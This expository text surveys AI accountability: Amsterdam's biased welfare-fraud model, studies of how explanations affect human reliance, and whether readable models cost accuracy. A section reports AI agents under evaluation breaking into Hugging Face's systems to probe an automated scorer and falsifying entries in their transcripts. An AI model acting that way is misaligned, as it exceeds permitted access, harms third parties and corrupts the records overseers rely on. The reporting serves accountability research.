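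In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. Investigative journalists who analysed the model confirm in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that it was an explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model that adds up a curve for each input. Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

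The city took most of the precautions that specialists recommend. It carried out data protection and human rights impact assessments and listed the model in the public Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, states that one employee would check whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too readily.

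Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, adds that the city consulted its data protection officer and Deloitte, who approved, but that a council of benefit recipients and their advocates did not approve. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Bovens classes this kind of consultation as participation rather than accountability because the people consulted can't impose any consequences.

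The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no effect on the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Nationality was not among the 15 inputs, so there was no nationality curve to inspect. The city found the bias by comparing outcomes between groups, which it could have done with any black-box model.

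Whom the model treated worse depended on the measure of fairness. Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not deserve investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

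The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged did not deserve investigation. This can happen because the share of people who deserved investigation, according to the city's own labels, differed between the groups. The table implies that it was about 47% for Dutch applicants (1 − 13.7/25.9) and about 60% for non-Dutch applicants (1 − 17.7/43.9). When groups differ in this way, a model can equalise all four measures only if it never wrongly flags anyone. The labels came from staff, whose judgements may also have been biased.

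Amsterdam chose the second measure, so that wrongful investigations would fall equally on each group. It then reweighted the old cases and retrained the model. Applicants with Western nationalities now counted for more if they had deserved investigation and for less if they had not, and the reverse was true for applicants with non-Western nationalities. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost vanished.

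In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the retrained model, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It flagged more people than planned and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The evidence for the comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because, according to the Pulitzer Center article, they reviewed the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse found that the model had fully replaced them.

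Lighthouse thinks the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real recipients. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged, but a low threshold doesn't readily explain why the bias changed direction.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers, although its own tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

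Outsiders could check most of this because Amsterdam gave Lighthouse the code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back only the totals. Lighthouse found a bias against applicants with children, which the city hadn't looked for. Lighthouse had to trust the city's totals. It saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Still, this arrangement gave outsiders far more information than a published model card would have, and other governments could copy it.

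### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

The Asilomar principle of failure transparency holds that people must be able to discover why an AI system caused harm. It had a serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate one.

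Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed it. According to OpenAI's report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, concluded the next day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. A monitoring tool had raised an alert as early as 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed several such signs. The company therefore held relevant records for weeks before anyone senior understood them.

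OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. It also invited two METR employees and one from Redwood, who worked at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out unusually clearly what the three could and couldn't do. OpenAI chose the dates to cover, and it agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

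In late July, METR had described what a thorough independent investigation would require, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. It got only part of that:

| What a thorough investigation needs | What METR had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
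| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' main message records, covering slightly over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, as the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The records were still valuable because the transcripts included the agents' written reasoning. METR concluded from it that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked. News reports had generally assumed that they wanted the answers to their test. Black-box access to a replacement model could hardly have settled the question of motive.

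Each transcript was millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, do most of the reading. METR reports that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whatever they were reading, and it can't rule out that the agents misled the investigators. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious.

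OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. METR could state publicly whether the cuts mattered. It wrote that, apart from these limits and any removals noted in the report, OpenAI had cut nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced its drafting, though it stands by its findings.

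A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, called the reliance on Sol unacceptable and compared the investigation to a cover-up. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data when they found gaps. METR's first visit was meant to last two days, with about 285 transcripts, and its final report would have been much weaker without the extra visits. The criticism of relying on Sol is harder to answer, because a similar investigation of a model that was actively deceiving people could fail without anyone noticing.

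METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt the company gave the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's July account, which included code and system evidence. People could therefore learn what the agents were trying to do, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

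The investigation satisfies only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. He accepts that an obligation to give an account can be self-imposed, as with voluntary audits. METR could question OpenAI and publish its judgement, but it could not compel answers, widen the scope or impose a remedy. Hugging Face, which was harmed, had to rely on what OpenAI chose to release.

### Which checks the law requires

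OpenAI let METR in voluntarily. The main legal duties discussed here apply to other organisations, and the strictest European ones have not started:

| Rule | What it requires | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly independent bias audit of hiring software, with a published summary | Binding, weakly enforced |
| EU Digital Services Act | Audits of very large online platforms' compliance with the Act | Binding |
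| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Quality management systems, among other duties | Postponed to December 2027 for uses such as credit, hiring and benefits |
| White House commitments of 2023 | Testing by company staff and outsiders before release | Voluntary |

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* says the AI Act's quality management systems appear to be a kind of audit. But a company manages its own quality system, so this is closer to an internal audit than to an independent inspection. The Digital Services Act covers how platforms meet their duties under it, so it would not have applied to Smart Check. If Amsterdam revived the model today, the GDPR would still require a data protection impact assessment, but the AI Act's high-risk rules would not yet apply.

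## What explanations do to people's trust and decisions

Audits are occasional, and investigations usually begin after the damage is done. From day to day, the main check on a system is often the doctor or loan officer who reads its advice and can overrule it. Supporters of Explainable AI hoped that explanations would help these people tell good advice from bad. In the off-switch game, an explanation had value only if it lowered the human's error rate. Researchers have since run many experiments to test whether real explanations reduce people's errors.

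### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who see an explanation may like it, understand the model better, trust the model more, or make better decisions. Researchers measure liking with ratings of usefulness or satisfaction, understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do, and trust usually with a questionnaire. They measure decisions by comparing people's final answers with the correct ones. Gunning and Aha describe how DARPA's teams assessed understanding, trust and task performance separately.

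An explanation can improve people's understanding of a model, or their trust in it, without improving their decisions. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation of DARPA's results, Turek reports that radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain a model could predict its answer better than they could tell whether the patient had a collapsed lung. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, plain AI advice raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further.

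Questionnaires are also a weak guide to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### How researchers count good and bad reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. To measure calibrated trust, researchers therefore need to count both how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

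Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 old applications for which the bank knows the right decision. An AI recommends approval or refusal and is right on 80 of them. These invented figures show what might happen when the bank adds explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 60 of 80 (75%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
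| Correct decisions | 70 | 74 |

The officer makes four more correct decisions but catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, because she now agrees with the AI more often, whether or not it is right. This helps her here because the AI is usually right. If it were right only half the time, the same change would lower her score from 62.5 to 57.5. The explanations raise her accuracy by 10 percentage points when the advice is correct and lower it by 20 when it is wrong, so they improve her decisions overall only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. She would have got 80 decisions right by following the AI every time.

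In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made people more likely to follow both correct and wrong advice, by similar amounts, so there was no evidence that they helped people tell the two apart.

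Simple counts also include cases in which an officer had already reached the right answer before seeing the AI agree, and so did not rely on it. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore have people answer, see the advice, and answer again. Researchers can then measure relative AI reliance, which is how often people who started out wrong switched when the AI was right, and relative self-reliance, which is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

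*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used both measures. Explanations that included similar examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that only listed important inputs. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The ranges are too wide to say much about the size of either effect, but examples seem to have made people more willing to change their minds, whether the AI was right or wrong.

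### DARPA's user studies

About 12,700 people took part in DARPA's user studies. Around 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example online, while researchers guided the other 1,900. Turek lists the main lessons:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for users to need them.
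- The mental effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- Measurements could change over time.
- Users' trust grew further when they could also give the system advice, for example by writing rules for a self-driving car.

The number of participants is impressive, but Turek gives no effect sizes, and the evaluation report he cites dates from May 2019, when the programme had two years left. Users' preference for explanations does not show that they decided better. The claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong is the most surprising of the lessons, because several later experiments found the reverse.

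Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, describe one of the studies DARPA paid for. They had 124 people watch an AI play a simple game in which a tank chooses which of four areas to attack. Participants saw heat maps of what the AI was attending to, bar charts of the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both described the AI's workings significantly better than those with no explanation. Before each of 14 moves, everyone tried to predict what the AI would do. Their success varied greatly from one move to the next in every group, and the researchers found no sign of improvement with practice.

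### A readable formula and an overpriced apartment

If explanations fail because they are unfaithful, a model that people can read directly should do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested such models in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which both formulas almost always gave the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour came from the model's presentation.

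In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula understood it well enough to guess its predictions better than the other participants could. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because participants' own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

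The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for having only one bedroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could read the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

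The formula on the screen was the model itself, so unfaithfulness can't explain this. The researchers suspected that people who were busy with the formula overlooked the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the readable model and the black box essentially disappeared for that group. Too much detail also seems to explain why, in the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula were worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

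The experiments show that being able to predict a model's output is different from being able to correct its mistakes. They don't show that readable models hamper experts, because all the participants were laypeople recruited online. An estate agent would probably notice a third bathroom sooner than they did.

### Can a person with explanations outperform the AI alone?

Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when they were given explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone identified 51.1% correctly, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Using the AI alone would have been more accurate than having it help people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would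 have raised their accuracy.

They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering reasoning questions from the American law-school entrance exam. The three tasks had 1,626 participants in total. On the review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time and participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so always agreeing with the AI would not earn it. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the exam questions.

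On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation, in the form of highlighted words, gave 88%, which is not significantly different. People also did better with the AI on the other two tasks, but explanations didn't significantly improve their results further.

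A rough calculation suggests that explanations added so little because participants could already do well using the AI's confidence score alone. The beer task had 50 reviews. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about, but on only 18 of the rest. A participant who accepted the 25 most confident answers and judged the other reviews unaided, at the usual 82% accuracy, would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 right, or 89%. This assumes that the reviews the AI was less confident about were no harder than average for people.

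The overall averages also hid opposite effects. On beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

Participants' opinions of the AI's help did not match their performance. On beer reviews, 57% found the help useful when it came with only a confidence score and 70% did when it came with explanations written by an expert, but their decisions were no better with the explanations.

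### Clinicians and a biased model

An explanation would be most valuable when a model is biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half of the clinicians saw the AI's predictions with heat maps of the parts of the X-ray it had used, and half saw only the predictions.

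The researchers had also deliberately trained some models to be biased. One, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted bones, which reveal age, rather than the lungs. Clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73%, and it changed as follows:

| AI's advice | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
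| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | About −9 points |

Healthcare Dive reports that heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the diagnostic accuracy clinicians lost when using biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* puts the loss with heat maps at about nine points. Most of the loss remained even though clinicians who saw a heat map centred on a patient's bones could in principle have concluded that the model was not diagnosing pneumonia.

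Nearly 67% of the clinicians did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so they may not have known what to look for. Training might help, and the researchers suggested that text could work better than images. The cases were written descriptions, and clinicians seeing a real patient would have other evidence to weigh against the AI's advice.

Other medical studies give little reason to expect large gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. In another, with 118 people who were not medical experts, counterfactual explanations did better than LIME on understanding,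 trust and satisfaction, but the reported gains did not include better decisions.

Positive results are hard to interpret without knowing whether the advice people received was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study used only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that made people agree with everything would have done well.

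### Explanations written by a language model

Doctors have to interpret a heat map themselves, whereas a language model can explain a diagnosis in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists who each diagnosed 20 real cases. A control group worked alone, and the others had help from GPT-4, which newer models had long surpassed by 2026. GPT-4 gave them a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

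Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step answers.

This is one of the strongest positive results for explanations, but part of it may be due to better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason in steps, against 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. In the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison left out many of the cases in which the format could matter most. In a separate analysis that adjusted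 for GPT-4's correctness, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped doctors identify and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses give this little support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning doesn't seem to have made wrong advice more persuasive or easier to reject. With the list of five diagnoses, radiologists followed the wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases.

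### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer convincing

Competent people explain things, so an explanation can raise someone's opinion of an AI before they have considered whether it is correct. Bansal and colleagues cite psychology research showing that people tend to agree with an explained claim even when the explanation is wrong. Their exam questions carried this risk. One of the researchers had written a short argument for every possible answer, so the AI's wrong answers came with arguments as polished as those for its right ones.

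Fluent text may make this worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people who read long written explanations tend to accept plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The radiologists' behaviour fits this pattern, because the correctness of GPT-4's explanation had only a limited effect on whether they followed its diagnosis.

Checking also takes effort. Suppose a loan officer needs ten minutes to check a recommendation thoroughly, and always finds the mistake if there is one. If the AI is wrong in one case out of five, she spends 50 minutes for each mistake she finds. If it is wrong in one case out of 20, she spends 200 minutes. As the AI improves, she finds fewer mistakes for the same effort, and she may sensibly stop checking. In the analysed comments from Bansal's study, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they used them to judge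 the AI's reasoning. Another 29 used the highlighted words to read the text faster.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. If a loan officer and an AI share a prejudice against the self-employed, for example, the officer probably won't notice when the AI's explanation is bad.

Looking at the underlying evidence may make people more cautious about relying on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions expressed more willingness to rely on it, while those who used the underlying evidence expressed less. This is only a correlation, so people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to use the evidence.

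### Ways to reduce overreliance, and what they cost

Researchers have tried many ways to improve appropriate reliance on AI, with mixed results. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, these attempts helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Nearly all the studies tested novices, and about a third used a simulated AI, so results in hospitals and banks could be better or worse.

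The most direct remedy is an explanation that makes the answer quick to verify. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely improve decisions unless they do this. In the same year, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported that explanations could reduce overreliance in maze puzzles, where a person can trace a proposed route much faster than find one. If the loan officer's check took one minute instead of ten, she would spend about 20 minutes, rather than 200, to find a mistake by an AI that errs once in 20 cases. A link to an overdraft on page 3 of a bank statement lets her check that fact quickly. But no link can show her whether the applicant will repay, because that has not happened yet. Many medical and financial predictions have the same problem.

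Afroogh and colleagues want experts to take over much of the checking by testing a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. They cite a review of 34 explanation systems published from 2019 to 2021, most of which offered only shallow explanations. The systems that adapted to users interactively helped understanding the most but were the least common. Expert testing spares the loan officer the effort, but someone has to pay the experts, and she still has to deal with the exceptions even if the system's average record is good.

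Users could make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the price of every apartment before they saw the model. Those who later saw its formula were better at correcting its mistakes than participants in the first two experiments. Because this compares separate experiments, other differences may have contributed. Deciding first also means doing the whole task, which loses most of the time the AI could save. Users may also resent it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that designs that force people to think reduced overreliance on AI, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

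Showing the AI's uncertainty takes less effort than explaining its answers, and Bansal's participants did well with it. Some developed rules of thumb, such as trusting the AI above 85% confidence. But everyone with AI help saw the confidence score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it. The scores also have to match the model's actual accuracy, and the researchers had to adjust theirs to achieve this. Even a well-adjusted score does not protect people when the AI is confident but wrong. Bansal and colleagues tried explaining two possible answers instead of one whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but they did not make significantly better decisions, because doubting its answer did not tell them which answer was right.

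*Adjust for Trust* proposes varying explanations according to the user's trust. Its researchers expected supporting explanations to do more good if users saw them only when their trust was low, because they would then be reading critically and be more likely to reject good advice. The system would need a reliable way to estimate each user's trust from moment to moment. A supporting explanation for a wrong answer could also persuade a rightly suspicious user to abandon a correct decision.

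Structured review requires more work from people but has produced some of the best results. Dodge and colleagues adapted a method the US Army has used since the 1970s to learn from exercises. A facilitator explains what the AI is supposed to do. The reviewer then predicts what should happen next, watches what the AI does, studies the explanation, and writes down why the AI acted that way and what it should change. Dodge and colleagues tested the procedure on experienced strategy-game players with no training in AI. Those who followed it reported an average of 13.2 problems with an AI player, compared with 6.3 for those who had the same explanations but didn't follow the procedure. They also found more of the AI's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

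The participants in that experiment were looking for faults, while Jabbour's clinicians were diagnosing patients, which may be why explanations helped the participants much more. This difference in task could also help reconcile DARPA's claim that explanations are most useful when the AI is wrong with the experiments that found the opposite. A bank could hardly put every loan application through a seven-step review with a facilitator, but it could review a few dozen decisions that way before buying a model and again each time the supplier retrains it.

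## Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Many people assume that a more understandable model must predict less well, a claim known as the accuracy-explanation trade-off. Its best-known illustration is a graph from DARPA's Explainable AI programme, in which Gunning and Aha placed types of model by performance and explainability. In the graph, deep learning performs best and is the hardest to explain, while decision trees perform worst and are the easiest to explain.

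The graph doesn't come from measurements. Neither axis has units, and Gunning and Aha call it "notional". They write only that there "seems to be" a tension. Researchers still cite their article for the trade-off. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) cites it and fairly describes the trade-off as "widely assumed".

People also use the same phrase to mean that a post-hoc explanation becomes less faithful as it gets simpler, which is a different problem. The invented bank's policy takes four if-then lines to state in full. The one-line explanation "we approve anyone with a steady income" is right for seven of the eight kinds of applicant, but the bank refuses people with a steady income, high debt and a short credit history. Shortening the explanation makes it less faithful but doesn't change the accuracy of the bank's decisions. Whether a readable model would predict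 repayment less accurately than a black box is a separate question that can be tested with data.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

In one sense, the trade-off holds by definition. If a class of models contains all the simple ones and some complicated ones, its best member must fit the training data at least as well as the best simple model. But a bank cares about new applicants, and a complicated model can do worse on them because it has also fitted chance patterns in the old data.

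Rudin and colleagues accept that extremely small models usually give up some accuracy. They deny that there is scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their argument runs as follows:

1. On tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful facts such as age and income, most learning algorithms predict about equally well.
2. This is probably because many different models fit such data about equally well.
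3. If there are many good models, at least one of them is likely to be simple.
4. Developers should therefore look for a simple model before they settle for a black box.

The statistician Leo Breiman called the second point the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set formally as

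R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average loss on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a small margin. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that gets at most 11% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

A bank that knows three yes-or-no facts about each applicant can distinguish eight kinds of applicant, which allows 2⁸ = 256 possible policies. Suppose past loans show clearly which decision is right for seven kinds, but people with a steady income, high debt and a short history repay exactly half the time. If wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals count equally, two policies tie for best. The policy that refuses these applicants needs the four-line rule list, while the one that approves them fits on one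 line, "approve anyone with a steady income". Each further kind of applicant that repays exactly half the time would double the number of best policies.

The third step is the weakest, because a class could contain many good models that are all complicated. Semenova and colleagues first consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of a class of 100,000. If a share r of the class is good, the chance that n random picks include no good model is about (1 − r)ⁿ. The table shows how many simple models are needed for the paper's performance guarantee to hold with 99% probability.

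| Share of all models that are good | Simple models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 5% | 104 |

Real simple models aren't a random sample. If an outcome depends on an exact combination of ten facts, every three-question decision tree may miss it. A more realistic version of the result assumes that the loss changes smoothly and that every complicated model has a simple one close to it. Under those assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees a simple, accurate model.

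Strictly, the guarantee depends on the Rashomon set for future cases, which nobody can observe. But Semenova and her co-authors suggest that if several standard algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and a readable model is worth looking for.

### Why data about people may favour simple models

Much of what happens to people is hard to predict from their records. For example, whether a former prisoner is arrested again within two years depends partly on whether he finds a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that this randomness, or noise, helps explain why simple models do well.

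A short calculation shows part of the reason. If chance reverses a share ρ of the outcomes, a model with error rate L ends up with an error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L.

Suppose a black box gets 10% of cases wrong and a readable model 11.5%. If chance reverses 20% of outcomes, their error rates rise to 26% and 26.9%. The gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9, which puts the readable model within one point of the best.

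The 2023 paper also argues that noise in data leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes performance on old data a worse guide to performance on new data. Analysts notice this when they test a model on cases they held back, so they switch to a simpler class of models. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models performs almost as well as the best one, which makes it easier to find one that is simpler still. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the decision trees that did best on held-back cases were shallower. On 19 datasets, simpler classes had larger Rashomon ratios.

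This explains well why simple models often work, but it doesn't show that they always will. A large ratio in a simple class means only that many models are close to the best simple one, which may itself be poor. Analysts can also deal with noise by averaging hundreds of trees, which steadies the predictions but produces a black box.

### A three-line rule and the COMPAS score

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret. In 2017, Elaine Angelino and colleagues, including Rudin, published a rule list that an algorithm had learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

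- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It and COMPAS were each right in about two cases out of three. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got a similar result in 2018. Their formula, which used only age and the number of previous convictions, was right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

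The comparison has several problems. Researchers fitted the simple models to defendants from Broward County, which gave those models an advantage over COMPAS, a tool designed for use in many places. COMPAS also gives scores from 1 to 10, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off to turn these into yes-or-no predictions. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein pointed out that ProPublica, the news organisation that assembled the data, had kept some reoffenders it should have left out, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%.

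Researchers and the company behind COMPAS also disagree about how complicated it is. Rudin and colleagues write that it could require more than 130 facts about a defendant, and that typing errors in them have affected outcomes. The company replied to Dressel and Farid that only six inputs affect the risk score and that most of the others are for assessing a defendant's needs. If that is true, COMPAS may be a fairly simple model that is opaque only because it is secret. The example would still be a strong argument against paying for a secret formula, but weak evidence that simple models can match complex ones.

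### How large a gap has to be

Small differences in accuracy are often due to chance. Suppose the invented bank tests a black box and a readable model on 1,000 old loans. Both are right on 800 and both are wrong on 140. Of the remaining 60, the black box alone is right on 33 and the readable model alone is right on 27. The black box is therefore right 83.3% of the time and the readable model 82.7%, a gap of 0.6 percentage points.

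Only the 60 cases on which one model was right and the other wrong affect the gap. If b is the number that only the black box got right, c the number that only the readable model got right, and n the number of cases, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 0.036) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0077,

or about 0.8 points. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of loans to another. Here it is larger than the gap, so the test doesn't show a real difference.

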